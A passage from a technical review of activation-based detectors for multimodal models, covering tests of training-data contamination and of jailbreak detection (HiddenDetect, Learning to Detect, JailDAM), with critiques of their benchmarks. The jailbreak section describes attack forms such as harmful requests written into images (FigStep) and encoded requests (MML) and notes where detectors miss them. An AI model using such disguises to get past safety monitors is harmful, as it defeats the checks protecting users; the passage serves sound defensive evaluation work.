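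The pooled set is *LUMIA*'s closest test for a general sign of exposure, one that doesn't depend on the dataset. For the larger model, the pooled AUC was 0.67 in the encoder and 0.63 in the language model. The averages over the seven separate datasets were 0.69 and 0.73, so pooling lowered the AUC by 0.02 in the encoder and 0.10 in the language model. Some of the drop may come from having only 100 members and 100 non-members per dataset. The pooled AUC is still not evidence of a general sign, because the probe trained on examples from all seven datasets and could have learned a separate cue for each. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh would be a much better test.

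### Which layer, and what choosing it adds

Averaged over the datasets, the probes worked best in the middle of each network. The AUC peaked around layers 8 to 9 and 15 in the vision encoder, and around layers 13 to 14 in the language model. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues normalised the AUCs before averaging them, so the peaks show where the probes did best but not by how much. In text models, the best layer depended on both the model and the data, so an investigator could not copy it from one model to another. For Pythia, the best layers were around 4 to 5 when the members were older than the non-members and around 15 to 16 otherwise. For GPT-Neo, another family of text models, the best layer was around 25.

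Reporting the best layer also inflates the AUCs. With 200 members and 200 non-members in each test, an uninformative probe has an expected AUC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.03. If a model has 25 layers with independent errors, the highest AUC among uninformative probes would average about 0.53 if the three runs are averaged before the best layer is picked, and about 0.56 if the best layer is picked in each run. The true inflation is probably smaller because errors at neighbouring layers tend to be similar. The paper also mentions no separate data for deciding when to stop training the probes, which could inflate the AUCs slightly more.

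By this estimate, the language model's AUCs of 0.55 and 0.57 on Magpie and the smaller model's 0.54 on TextCaps are weak evidence at best. The results near 0.6 are somewhat inflated, and those on ScienceQA and IconQA are far too high for the choice of layer to explain. Magpie also provides a check. The model requires an image, so Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues paired every Magpie text with the same black picture. The encoder therefore had no information about membership, and its AUCs were 0.51 and 0.52, close to the expected 0.5.

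Later work on image-text models includes Wu and colleagues' blurring method, described earlier, which also uses internal vectors. The method takes these vectors from the projector's output, before the language model has processed the image, so it doesn't test whether the middle layers that *LUMIA* identified hold a trace of training.

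## Do these detectors find training exposure or only differences between datasets?

A probe that separates members from non-members may be detecting exposure or some other difference between the two sets. If the members are photographs from 2014 and the non-members are photographs from 2024, a probe can separate them by the phones and cars in the pictures. It would do equally well on a model that had trained on neither set. Such differences seem to explain much of the detectors' success on the best-known benchmarks, where classifiers that never use the model often match or beat them. When researchers have chosen at random which examples to train on, probes on activations have found very little sign of exposure.

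Probes are more prone than output-based methods to detecting differences between datasets instead of training exposure. Perplexity reduces an input to one number, whereas an activation vector contains thousands, many of which depend on what is in the picture or how the question is worded. A probe can combine any of these numbers to tell the datasets apart.

### Blind baselines

The most direct check is a blind baseline, a classifier that uses the data but not the model. If the two sets differ only in exposure, its AUC should be about 0.5. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2026) ran this check on several membership benchmarks. For images, they computed simple features, such as local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours. They then trained and tested a small classifier on these features using five-fold cross-validation.

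Simple features have an advantage here over a large pretrained vision network, because the network might itself have trained on the members and would then not be blind.

| Benchmark | Best attack that uses the model, AUC | Blind classifier, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| VL-MIA, Flickr images | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA, Flickr-2k images | 0.740 | 0.986 |
| VL-MIA, DALL-E images | 0.840 | 0.999 |
| VL-MIA, text of 32 tokens | 0.962 | 0.849 |
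| VL-MIA, text of 64 tokens | 0.993 | 0.955 |
| WikiMIA-24 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| WikiMIA-hard | 0.640 | 0.577 |

The blind classifier separated VL-MIA's images almost perfectly. Early attacks that use the model had AUCs of about 0.71 on both the Flickr and the DALL-E images, and even the best later attacks did worse than the blind classifier. The attacks may still detect some memory of training images, but their scores on VL-MIA aren't evidence of it, because an attack could get the same score by picking up part of the difference that the blind classifier found.

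On VL-MIA's text, the attacks did better than the blind classifier, but this isn't clear evidence of memory either. A blind score is only a lower bound on how well the sets can be separated without the model, and a better blind classifier might score higher. The earlier AUC of 0.99 for perplexity on LLaVA's instruction-tuning answers is much less impressive given that the blind classifier scored 0.955.

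LAION-MI, a set of web images with captions, is the only image benchmark that passed. At a false positive rate of 1%, the blind classifier detected 1.11% of members, where guessing would detect 1%. Unpublished results from a FiMMIA co-author put its AUC on these images at 0.52. In the same results, a blind test on the captions detected 8.9% of members at the same 1% false positive rate. Members and non-members therefore seem hard to tell apart by their images but not by their captions, so an image-text benchmark needs a check on both. The best published attack on LAION-MI detected only 2.42% of members, though it targeted an image generator, not a language model.

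Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues list blind classifiers among the earlier methods that *LUMIA*'s probes outperform. On WikiMIA, their probe had an AUC of 0.99 and the blind classifier had 0.987, so the activations added almost nothing. The gap was larger on a set of scientific papers split by month, where the probe had an AUC of 0.93 and the blind classifier had 0.684. But a language model's activations contain far more information about a text's topic and style than a few simple rules capture, so the probe could have beaten the blind classifier just by being better at recognising newer papers.

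*LUMIA*'s results on another text benchmark depend heavily on how many word sequences the non-members may share with the training data. For medical papers from PubMed, its probe on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia had an AUC of 0.58 when non-members could share up to 80% of their 13-word sequences, and 0.98 when they could share at most 20% of their 7-word sequences. Part of the rise may be legitimate, since a "non-member" that mostly repeats training text is partly a member. But the stricter filter also selects unusual papers, which a probe can recognize without detecting any training exposure.

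### What FiMMIA detects

Emelyanov and colleagues also built a detector, which takes a different approach to the problem. It uses the model's loss and not its activations. The idea is that rewording a question should raise the loss more if the model has memorised the original. The detector works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a benchmark, and keep the original model as the clean version.
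2. Make 24 altered versions of each question. Six have some words masked and refilled by another language model, six have words removed, six have words duplicated, and six have words swapped.
3. Run the question and its altered versions through both models, with the image unchanged, and record the losses.
4. Convert each text into a vector with a separate text encoder.
5. Train a small neural network to tell from the differences in loss and in text vectors which of the two models produced the losses.

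For question $x$ and altered version $x_k'$, the network's inputs are

$$\Delta L_k = L(x) - L(x_k'), \qquad \Delta e_k = e(x) - e(x_k')$$

where $L$ is the loss and $e$ is the text vector. The first is rescaled by its mean and standard deviation. The final score is the network's average output over the 24 versions.

Suppose swapping two words raises the clean model's loss from 1.1 to 1.5 and the fine-tuned model's loss from 0.4 to 1.3. Then $\Delta L_k$ is −0.4 for the clean model and −0.9 for the fine-tuned one. The text vectors are the same for both models and only show how large a change in loss to expect from that edit.

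This design removes the main problem with VL-MIA. Every question appears once with each label, so the network can't separate the labels by date, topic or style. Emelyanov and colleagues also used a Russian benchmark with 11 image datasets and split each one at random for training and testing.

The preprint version of *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports results for six image-text models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Detectors trained and tested on the same model had AUCs between 0.962 and 0.997. They often worked on other models too, but not reliably. A detector trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an AUC of 0.902 on a LLaVA model but only 0.658 on Gemma-3-4B. A detector trained on the LLaVA model had an AUC of 0.991 on the same Gemma model, higher than its 0.977 on LLaVA.

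These high scores show that the detector can tell a fine-tuned model from a clean one when both get the same question, which is usually not what an investigator needs to know. Fine-tuning can also change the loss on questions that the model didn't train on, so the detector still needs the test described earlier, which compares two random halves of a benchmark within one model. The experiments also don't show whether the detector works for exposure during pre-training or for leaks of an image alone, since the altered versions always kept the original image.

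It is also unclear why methods like this work. One popular explanation is that a training example lies at the bottom of a valley in the loss, so that any small change to the input raises it. The curvature of the loss around an input is described by its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At the bottom of a valley, the curvature is positive in every direction, and the sum of these curvatures, called the trace, should be large for members. One can estimate the trace by averaging over random vectors $v$ whose entries are +1 or −1:

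$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[v^\top H v\right]$$

The same FiMMIA co-author tested this explanation in unpublished experiments. If it were right, a direct estimate of the trace should detect members well. On GPT-J-6B, a text model, its AUC was about 0.5, lower than even the weakest method based on altering the text. For several multimodal models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, the largest curvatures looked the same for leaked and non-leaked examples, and some were negative. A negative curvature means that the loss falls in some direction, so the input isn't at a local minimum of the loss.

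The finding has not been peer reviewed, and it concerns the input space, so activations at later layers could still differ in shape. It also doesn't contradict FiMMIA's results. Replacing or swapping a word is a large change to the input, and the curvature at the original input may be a poor predictor of the loss after that change.

### LUMIA's check on its images

*LUMIA* has the highest membership scores for activations of image-text models, including 0.99 on ScienceQA. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues did consider whether the members and non-members might differ in other ways. Their use of official splits avoids VL-MIA's obvious mismatch between old and new photographs. They also compared two average statistics for the images in each split:

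- **Hash variation.** A hash turns a greyscale image into a short code based on its brightness, and similar images get similar codes.
- **Structural similarity.** This compares the brightness, contrast and structure of images.

| Dataset | Gap in hash variation (points) | Gap in structural similarity (points) | Language-model AUC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| IconQA | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
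| A-OKVQA | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| ChartQA | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| MathV360K | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| TextCaps | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The gaps between members and non-members are small. ScienceQA's hash variation, for example, was 30.36 for members and 29.56 for non-members. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also argue that larger gaps don't consistently come with a higher AUC. IconQA has a high AUC with small gaps, while MathV360K has the same gap in structural similarity as ScienceQA but a much lower AUC. They conclude that the nature of each dataset or the difficulty of its task explains the scores better than any difference between the splits.

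The check makes some crude differences unlikely. If one split had consisted mostly of near-identical diagrams and the other of varied photographs, the averages would probably have differed. But both statistics seem to measure how similar the images within a split are to one another, so a thousand varied photographs of cats and a thousand equally varied photographs of dogs could have the same averages, even though a classifier could easily separate them.

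The comparison with AUC is also weak. Across the six datasets, the gap in hash variation has a correlation of about 0.58 with the AUC in the table, but this positive correlation depends entirely on ScienceQA, which has both the largest gap and the highest AUC. Without ScienceQA, the correlation is about −0.79. Six datasets are too few to show whether such gaps affect AUC.

The check covers only images. Its biggest omission is the questions, which, as noted earlier, probably supplied much of the signal on ScienceQA. Even a small difference in formatting between the questions in the two splits could be enough for a probe to tell them apart. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues observe that probes have lower AUCs on datasets with a fixed question template than on datasets with varied questions. They take this to mean that repetitive prompts protect against membership inference, but we would expect the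 same pattern if the probes were detecting differences in wording.

A blind classifier trained on the images and questions together would be a much better check and would need only the same 2,000 examples per dataset. If it had an AUC of 0.99 on ScienceQA, the probe's result would be no evidence of memory. An AUC near 0.5 would make memory much more plausible, though the classifier might still have missed a difference that the model's activations reveal.

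### Braun's protocol

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tries to build a probe test for training exposure that can't give a false positive because of dataset differences. This August 2026 preprint has a single author and covers only text models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

The protocol first requires two exchangeable sets of examples, meaning that someone who saw only the examples could do no better than chance at guessing which set each came from. Braun describes three ways to get such sets. The best is to choose at random which examples to put in the training data, which makes the sets exchangeable by design. The second is to commission new questions that closely match an existing benchmark, as in GSM1k, which mirrors the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The third is to use the training and validation portions of one collection. The last two methods give only approximately exchangeable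 sets, which need a blind check. Sets from different dates or websites don't qualify, so most existing benchmarks have no suitable comparison set.

The second rule is to take activations before the answer. Contamination makes a model more likely to get the answer right. If the activations also cover the correct answer, a probe can detect how probable the model finds that answer, and its score then reflects only the model's high accuracy. Stopping at the end of the question reduces this problem but doesn't quite remove it. The model uses the vector at that position to choose the first word of its answer, so the vector may still reflect the model's confidence.

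Braun shows in simulations that subtracting the blind classifier's accuracy from the probe's can be a badly misleading way to measure memory. The simulated data contained no effect of exposure, so a valid test should have raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. The false alarm rate was 3% with 96 blind features but 99% with 1,200. The extra features made the blind classifier harder to fit, so its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the probe appeared to have an advantage. An investigator could therefore create or remove evidence of contamination by changing the number of blind features.

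Braun instead compares the probe's accuracy between layers:

$$T = \sum_l w_l A_l, \qquad \sum_l w_l = 0$$

Here $A_l$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $l$ and $w_l$ is a fixed weight. For three layers with weights −1, 0 and 1 and accuracies of 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60, $T = 0.60 - 0.55 = 0.05$. Subtracting a blind accuracy of 0.52 from every layer leaves $T$ unchanged, so $T$ does not depend on the size of the blind baseline. The assumption is that differences in wording are already present in the first layer, whereas a trace of memory should appear later.

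But differences in wording can also become easier or harder to detect as the model processes a text. To measure this, Braun builds a placebo baseline. He takes examples believed to be absent from the training data and divides them by some surface feature into two groups that are about as easy to separate at the first layer as the real sets. Neither group contains members, so any change in accuracy at later layers has nothing to do with exposure. The corrected score is

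$$T_{\text{adj}} = \sum_l w_l\left(A_l - A_l^{\text{placebo}}\right)$$

If the placebo accuracies are 0.55, 0.57 and 0.58, the placebo's own contrast is 0.03 and the corrected score is 0.02. On WikiMIA, the placebo accuracy differed by up to 29.1 percentage points between layers, so the correction can change the score substantially.

A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a score this high. It shuffles the labels, refits the probe, recalculates the score and repeats this many times. If 14 of 1,999 shuffles give a score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (14 + 1)/(1,999 + 1) = 0.0075. Refitting matters because a probe trained on a different sample would have somewhat different weights. Braun uses a type of linear probe for which the test takes seconds instead of hours.

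### No contamination found

Braun first ran the protocol on two small Pythia models. On WikiMIA, a blind classifier was about 85.5% accurate, so the protocol gave no verdict even though the corrected scores were significantly positive. On training and validation text from the GitHub and Wikipedia parts of the Pile, the blind classifier was 49% to 52% accurate, and the protocol found no sign of exposure. Choi and colleagues found signs of exposure in similar splits of the Pile, but nearly all of their signal came from fine-tuning the model, which Braun doesn't do.

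The most informative test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. They had added a random subset of the test questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, to its training data. Braun compared those questions with the ones from the same file that had been left out of training. A blind classifier was 50.8% to 51.5% accurate at telling the two groups apart, as expected from a random split.

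| Copies in the training data | Text given to the model | Corrected score | p-value, baseline treated as exact | p-value, baseline variance included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Full record | +0.0108 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 50 | Full record | +0.0035 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | +0.0049 | 0.080 | 0.221 |

One of the four results was significant at first, but Braun gives several reasons to doubt it. The model with 50 copies should have shown a stronger effect than the one with 7, but it didn't. The shorter text gave a score with the opposite sign. The result was also significant only because of the placebo correction.

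That correction is itself an estimate, and its value depends on how the placebo examples are randomly divided. When Braun repeated the division eight times for each test, the standard deviation of the correction was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation scores. The original p-value did not account for this uncertainty. A one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. With a ratio of 1.31, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} \approx 1.65$ times as large, so the result is only about 1.47 standard deviations above the mean. The p-value is then about 0.07, close to the 0.0745 that Braun calculated. None of the ten audits, six on Pythia and four on the contaminated models, showed contamination.

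The protocol could have missed a real trace. Braun describes the model with 50 copies as having demonstrably memorised the questions, so a sensitive detector should have detected this. The protocol has detected planted effects only in simulations, where it needed a difference of about one to two percentage points between layers to detect them 80% of the time. It would be less sensitive on real models, where the variance is higher. It would also miss a trace that raised the probe's accuracy equally at every layer.

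For the PIQA test, the placebo correction may have been unnecessary. It is meant to remove differences between the two sets, but random assignment already leaves any such differences to chance, which the permutation test accounts for. A simpler approach would be to test whether the probe is more accurate with the real labels than with shuffled ones. In the one case that was significant at first, the contrast between layers was not significant without the correction.

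The protocol would also need changes to work on images. It relies on the assumption that the first layer contains only surface information, which is reasonable for word vectors. In a model such as LLaVA, image vectors pass through a trained encoder and projector before they reach that layer, so they could already contain a trace of exposure. Features computed directly from the pixels would be a safer starting point.

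### Pooling weak signals

Braun's protocol tests a whole set of questions because training exposure may leave a signal too weak to classify individual questions. Pooling the questions can make a weak signal detectable, but it can also make a small difference between datasets detectable.

Suppose a membership score has an AUC of 0.55. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between the two means, in standard deviations, is

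$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}) = 1.414 \times 0.126 \approx 0.18$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. This is almost useless for a single question. At a false positive rate of 5%, the score would detect only about 7% of members. But with $n$ questions in each set, the difference between the two averages has a z-score of

$$z = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

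With 500 questions in each set, $z$ is about 2.8, giving a two-sided p-value of about 0.005. A score too weak to classify a single question can therefore give fairly strong evidence about a whole benchmark.

If the suspect questions are slightly shorter than the comparison questions and this shifts the score by 0.18 standard deviations, $z$ is again about 2.8. The p-value shows that the two sets differ, but not why. A dataset difference in the opposite direction could also cancel the effect of exposure and make a contaminated benchmark look clean.

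Collecting more questions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a dataset difference alone gives an AUC of 0.52. With 500 questions in each set, $z$ is about 1.1, which is not statistically significant, but with 5,000 it is about 3.5. A blind check on a few hundred examples can therefore miss a difference that later produces a convincing false result on several thousand, so the check should use at least as many examples as the main test.

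### A clean test for images and text

Random assignment avoids most of these problems, because researchers don't have to find and correct every difference between the sets. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) is a useful example. It uses only text and measures how much exposure raises scores, not whether a detector can find that exposure, but the same design would suit a test of detectors.

Singh created 2,048 sets of programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task has four possible values, and the correct one depends on a private fact that the model can't work out from the task. Singh divided the tasks in each language into two balanced halves. For each model, Singh trained one adapter (a small set of added weights) on the private facts for the first half and another on those for the second half. Every task therefore has an exposed and an unexposed result, both from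 models with the same amount of extra training.

Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing among four options. Exposure raised it by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across both models (Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B) and both languages. Rewording the tasks hardly changed the effect. These gains are modest given that each fact appeared 64 times in the training data, with 32 copies in each of two formats. Models can often answer real benchmark questions, by contrast, without having seen them.

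For images, a researcher could write several thousand new questions about unpublished photographs and assign them at random to halves A and B. One copy of a multimodal model would train on half A and another on half B, both with the same ordinary training data mixed in. For each copy, the researcher would then fit a probe to the activations from before the answer on some of the questions and test it on the rest. Questions about the same photograph would have to stay together, because otherwise the probe's results could depend on features of that photograph.

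Using two copies makes it possible to separate exposure from differences between the questions. Suppose the average membership scores are:

| | Model trained on half A | Model trained on half B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in half A | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Questions in half B | 0.55 | 0.57 |

In the first model, members (half A) score 0.07 higher than non-members. Half A also scores 0.03 higher than the other half in the second model, which didn't train on it. Each half scores only 0.02 higher in the model that trained on it than in the other model, so exposure accounts for 0.02 of the 0.07 gap and differences between the questions account for the remaining 0.05. This calculation assumes that the two probes use the same scale.

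The same experiment could show which part of a leaked question the probe detects. The researcher could divide half A at random into three groups and train the first model on the complete questions from one group, the photographs from another with unrelated captions, and only the question text from the third. The second model would be trained on half B in the same way. Results for the photographs with unrelated captions would show how often the probe flags a photograph that the model has seen without the benchmark's question about it.

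The number of questions should depend on the weakest effect worth finding. An expected $z$ of 2.8 gives about an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Liu and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.54 on questions that appeared once in the training data. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size in one model, a test would need about 780 questions in each half. For an AUC of 0.52, it would need about 3,100 in each half. These counts exclude the questions used to fit the probe.

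## Can hidden states reveal an attack delivered through text or images?

Attacks are easier to label than training exposure, because researchers usually assemble the attacks themselves and know which inputs are harmful. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, which often disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to hack a government database may do so if the user writes the request inside a picture. Several detectors use a model's activations to identify such requests, with reported AUCs above 0.9 and sometimes close to 1. Many of these results have the weakness described in the previous section, because the attacks and the harmless inputs come from different datasets. On a harder test, the best detector still had an AUC of about 0.98, but it and a close variant wrongly flagged between 10% and 25% of harmless inputs at their chosen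 thresholds. All of this evidence comes from open-weight models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The detectors covered here read the activation at the last input token. The model hasn't started its reply at that point, so a system can block the request before any harmful text appears. The detectors' developers assume that a harmful request leaves a recognisable trace at this position even when the model goes on to comply.

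There is some direct evidence that hidden states can reveal an attack. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that a request was unsafe, using only plain requests with no jailbreaks. They then disguised harmful requests with five jailbreak methods. The average probabilities for these requests were generally lower than for undisguised harmful requests but higher than for safe ones.

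### Signs of a refusal

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, measure how close the model is to refusing. They collected replies to harmful image-and-text prompts and listed words that are common in refusals, such as "sorry". They then applied the model's output matrix to the last token's activation at every layer, as in the logit lens described earlier, and added any refusal-related words among the five highest-scoring tokens. The published list has 20 tokens. The refusal score at layer $l$ is

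$$F^{l} = \cos\left(h_T^{l} W,\ r\right)$$

where $W$ is the output matrix and $r$ has a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, "sorry", "unfortunately", "the" and "a", so $r = (1, 1, 0, 0)$. A layer that gives them scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1 has a refusal score of 0.82, and one that gives them 0, 1, 3 and 1 has a refusal score of 0.21.

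To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues compared six unsafe prompts with six safe ones and kept the range of layers where the gap in refusal score between the two groups was larger than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this was layers 16 to 29. The detector outputs the area under the refusal score across that range. The choice of layers strongly affected detection of FigStep, an attack that puts the harmful request in an image as text. The AUC was 0.83 with the chosen layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50 without the chosen layers.

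Jiang and colleagues report average AUCs of 0.922 on LLaVA, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL, across two text tests and two image tests. They call the method training-free, and it fits no classifier, but it does need the twelve labelled prompts.

It isn't clear that the score measures refusal. The token list includes "criminal", "illegal", "deadly" and "dangerous", and a harmless question about the history of crime might raise the scores of these tokens too. To show that the chosen layers affect refusals, Jiang and colleagues multiplied the weights in layers 16 to 29 by 1.2. LLaVA then refused 49 harmless prompts with alarming words, up from 33. But they don't report what happens when other layers are scaled by the same amount, so the experiment doesn't show that these layers affect refusals more than others do.

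Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal score is lower for jailbreaks than for direct harmful requests and peaks at a later layer. The peak comes later still when the jailbreak includes a generated image. They conclude that processing an image delays the model's safety response and makes attacks more likely to succeed. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a set of curves for four kinds of query, which also differ in wording.

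Other researchers have had much less consistent results with HiddenDetect. All the AUCs below are for LLaVA-1.6-7B:

| Attacks | Harmless inputs | Tested by | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | Jiang and colleagues | 0.997 |
| MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet v2 | Hua and colleagues | 0.827 |
| FigStep | MM-Vet | Jiang and colleagues | 0.846 |
| FigStep | MM-Vet v2 | Hua and colleagues | 0.577 |
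| HADES | SEED-Bench | Liang and colleagues | 0.998 |
| MML | SEED-Bench | Liang and colleagues | 0.453 |

MM-Vet, MM-Vet v2 and SEED-Bench are ordinary benchmarks of questions about images. Hua and colleagues got a much lower AUC than the other team on both MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, even though they used the same model and took their harmless inputs from a newer version of the same benchmark. Neither paper explains the difference, which could come from how each team formatted its prompts or chose its examples.

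The failure on MML is easier to understand. MML encodes the harmful request and has the model decode it. If the model does the decoding in its reply, its hidden state at the last input token may show little sign of refusal, and a detector that relies on such signs would miss the attack.

### Training without attacks

A detector fitted to known jailbreaks may miss new ones. Liang and colleagues therefore built a detector, Learning to Detect, that uses no jailbreaks in training. It works as follows:

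1. Collect harmless visual questions from GQA, a benchmark of questions about pictures, and harmful requests from AdvBench, a list of unsafe prompts. Generate a matching image for each.
2. Train a linear classifier at every layer on 100 pairs of these inputs, so that each layer gives a probability that the input is unsafe.
3. Keep the layers where the classifier is at least 90% accurate, and combine their probabilities into one vector, $S$.
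4. Train an autoencoder to rebuild $S$ for 320 harmless inputs.
5. Score a new input by the rebuilding error, $\delta = \lVert \hat S - S\rVert^2$, where $\hat S$ is the rebuilt vector.

For a typical harmless question, every probability might be near zero, and the autoencoder learns to rebuild such vectors. If a jailbreak produces probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 at three layers, the autoencoder rebuilds them with a large error. It can also detect an unusual combination of probabilities when no single one is high enough to be flagged. Replacing the autoencoder with a separate threshold for each layer lowered the average AUC to between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the model.

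Liang and colleagues tested the detector on LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and CogVLM, using five jailbreak methods for each. The average AUC was 0.9999 on all three models, and the lowest of the 15 results was 0.9997. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught at least 99.8% of the attacks in every case.

The harmless inputs in this test were 400 questions from SEED-Bench. When Liang and colleagues replaced them with 400 questions from MM-Vet v2, the average AUC fell to 0.980 on LLaVA, 0.982 on Qwen and 0.968 on CogVLM, and the lowest result fell to 0.891. These results are still good, but the whole drop came from changing the harmless questions, because the attacks and the detector were the same.

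The change probably had a much larger effect on false alarms than on AUC. Liang and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the rebuilding errors on about 200 other harmless questions, which was 0.075 for LLaVA. Their reported F1 score implies that about 10 of the 400 SEED-Bench questions (2.4%) exceeded it. The average error on the harmless MM-Vet v2 questions was 0.107, well above the threshold. The averages for Qwen and CogVLM also exceeded their thresholds. The paper doesn't give the false positive rate on MM-Vet v2, but with averages this high, it could easily be several times the 10% that a 90th-percentile threshold is meant to produce.

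One explanation is that the classifiers learned to detect more than harmfulness. The paper's example of a safe input is "Is the light vehicle tall and large?", and its example of an unsafe one asks how to hack into government databases. A classifier could separate these by recognising that the first asks about the contents of a picture. Most SEED-Bench questions do too, but MM-Vet also tests skills such as writing, so its questions may look less like the safe training examples.

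The accuracy of the early layers fits this explanation. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate by the fourth layer, whereas in text-only models they usually reach that accuracy at about the tenth. Liang and colleagues suggest that visual information makes the concept of safety emerge earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Jiang and colleagues that images delay the refusal signal, unless the two teams measured different things. They may have, because telling a visual question from an instruction would be easy in an early layer and has little to do with refusal.

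The rebuilding errors for MML also suggest that the detector responds partly to the form of an attack. Liang and colleagues applied MML and three other methods to the same set of harmful requests. On LLaVA, the errors had standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.24 for the other three methods but only 0.014 for MML, so MML attacks scored almost the same whatever they asked for. The experiment included no harmless requests in the same code, so it can't show whether the detector would flag those too. Flagging every encoded request might be acceptable, since few ordinary users send them.

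This is a general gap in tests of attack detectors. If a test disguises all of its harmful inputs and none of its harmless ones, a detector can get a perfect score by recognising disguises. To check whether a detector responds to harm or only to the disguise, researchers could put harmless requests through each jailbreak method and count how often the detector flags them. For example, they could encode a request for a cake recipe with MML, or write one in an image as FigStep does.

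### A near-perfect score from 414 examples

Hua and colleagues showed how easy one popular test is by building a very simple detector for it. The test comes from the developers of JailDAM, the one-class detector described earlier. Its harmless examples come from MM-Vet v2, with 80% (414 questions) used for training and the rest for testing. The attacks come from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K.

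The simple detector fits one Gaussian to the activations of the 414 harmless questions at layer 16 of LLaVA and scores every new input by its Mahalanobis distance. It has no examples of attacks and no trained projection. These were the overall AUCs:

| Detector | Vectors from | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.994 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FLAVA | 0.977 |
| Third-nearest neighbour | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.964 |
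| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.955 |
| GradSafe | LLaVA's gradients | 0.851 |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA, layers 16 to 29 | 0.805 |

Hua and colleagues treat 0.994 as evidence that the test is too easy rather than as a new record, because all the harmless inputs come from one dataset, MM-Vet v2, and the detector has already processed 80% of it. A detector that recognised MM-Vet v2 questions and flagged everything else would score extremely well, but it would also flag harmless questions from any other source.

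The FLAVA result supports their interpretation. FLAVA is an image-text model unrelated to LLaVA, so its vectors contain no information about how LLaVA responds to a request. Its AUC of 0.977 means that the content and style of the inputs are enough to separate most attacks from MM-Vet v2. FLAVA serves the same purpose here as the blind baselines in membership tests.

Hua and colleagues also plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation. The harmless and malicious inputs in the JailDAM test's datasets formed clearly separate clusters, but the clusters overlapped substantially when the researchers added other datasets. For example, Alpaca, a collection of harmless text instructions, overlapped with both FigStep and AdvBench. The JailDAM test contains no harmless text-only inputs, even though people often use multimodal models without an image.

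When Liang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on raw activations instead of the classifiers' probabilities, the average AUC was between 0.15 and 0.48, depending on the model. An AUC below 0.5 means that attacks tended to look more normal than harmless questions did. Their harmless training and test questions came from different benchmarks, whereas Hua and colleagues took both from MM-Vet v2. The two detectors differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it also suggests that unusual activations are a poor sign of an attack when the harmless inputs come from a new source.

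The best check would be to treat a new harmless dataset as an attack. If the simple detector separated radiology questions from MM-Vet v2 with an AUC near 0.99, its score on real attacks would be very weak evidence that it detects attacks. Hua and colleagues tested JailDAM on such questions, but they don't report the same check for their own Mahalanobis detector.

The same criticism applies to HiddenDetect's image tests, where all the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet, and to both tests by Liang and colleagues. It is weaker for HiddenDetect, because the method isn't fitted to MM-Vet.

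### A harder test

Hua and colleagues then built a test with more varied inputs:

| | Harmless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Training, text only | Alpaca (500), OpenAssistant (282) | AdvBench (300), DAN (150) |
| Training, with images | MM-Vet (218) | JailbreakV-28K, two attack types (550) |
| Testing, text only | XSTest (250), FigTxt (300) | XSTest (200), FigTxt (350) |
| Testing, with images | VizWiz (450) | Perturbed images (200), FigStep (150) |

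All the harmless test inputs come from datasets that the detector didn't train on, and FigStep is an attack type missing from the training data. More than half of the test inputs come from XSTest and FigTxt, which contain both harmless and malicious prompts. XSTest's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, and half of the harmless prompts in FigTxt copy the step-by-step format of FigStep's text. This partly provides the missing control described above.

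A detector also can't do well just by checking whether an input contains an image. In the training data, 72% of inputs with images are malicious, but in the test data only 44% are. A detector that flagged every input with an image would flag 39% of the attacks and 45% of the harmless inputs.

The images are still a weak point. Only the harmless ones come from VizWiz, a benchmark of everyday photographs and questions, so a detector could separate the two groups by the type of picture or question. The main results combine text and images, so they don't show how well the detectors work on images alone.

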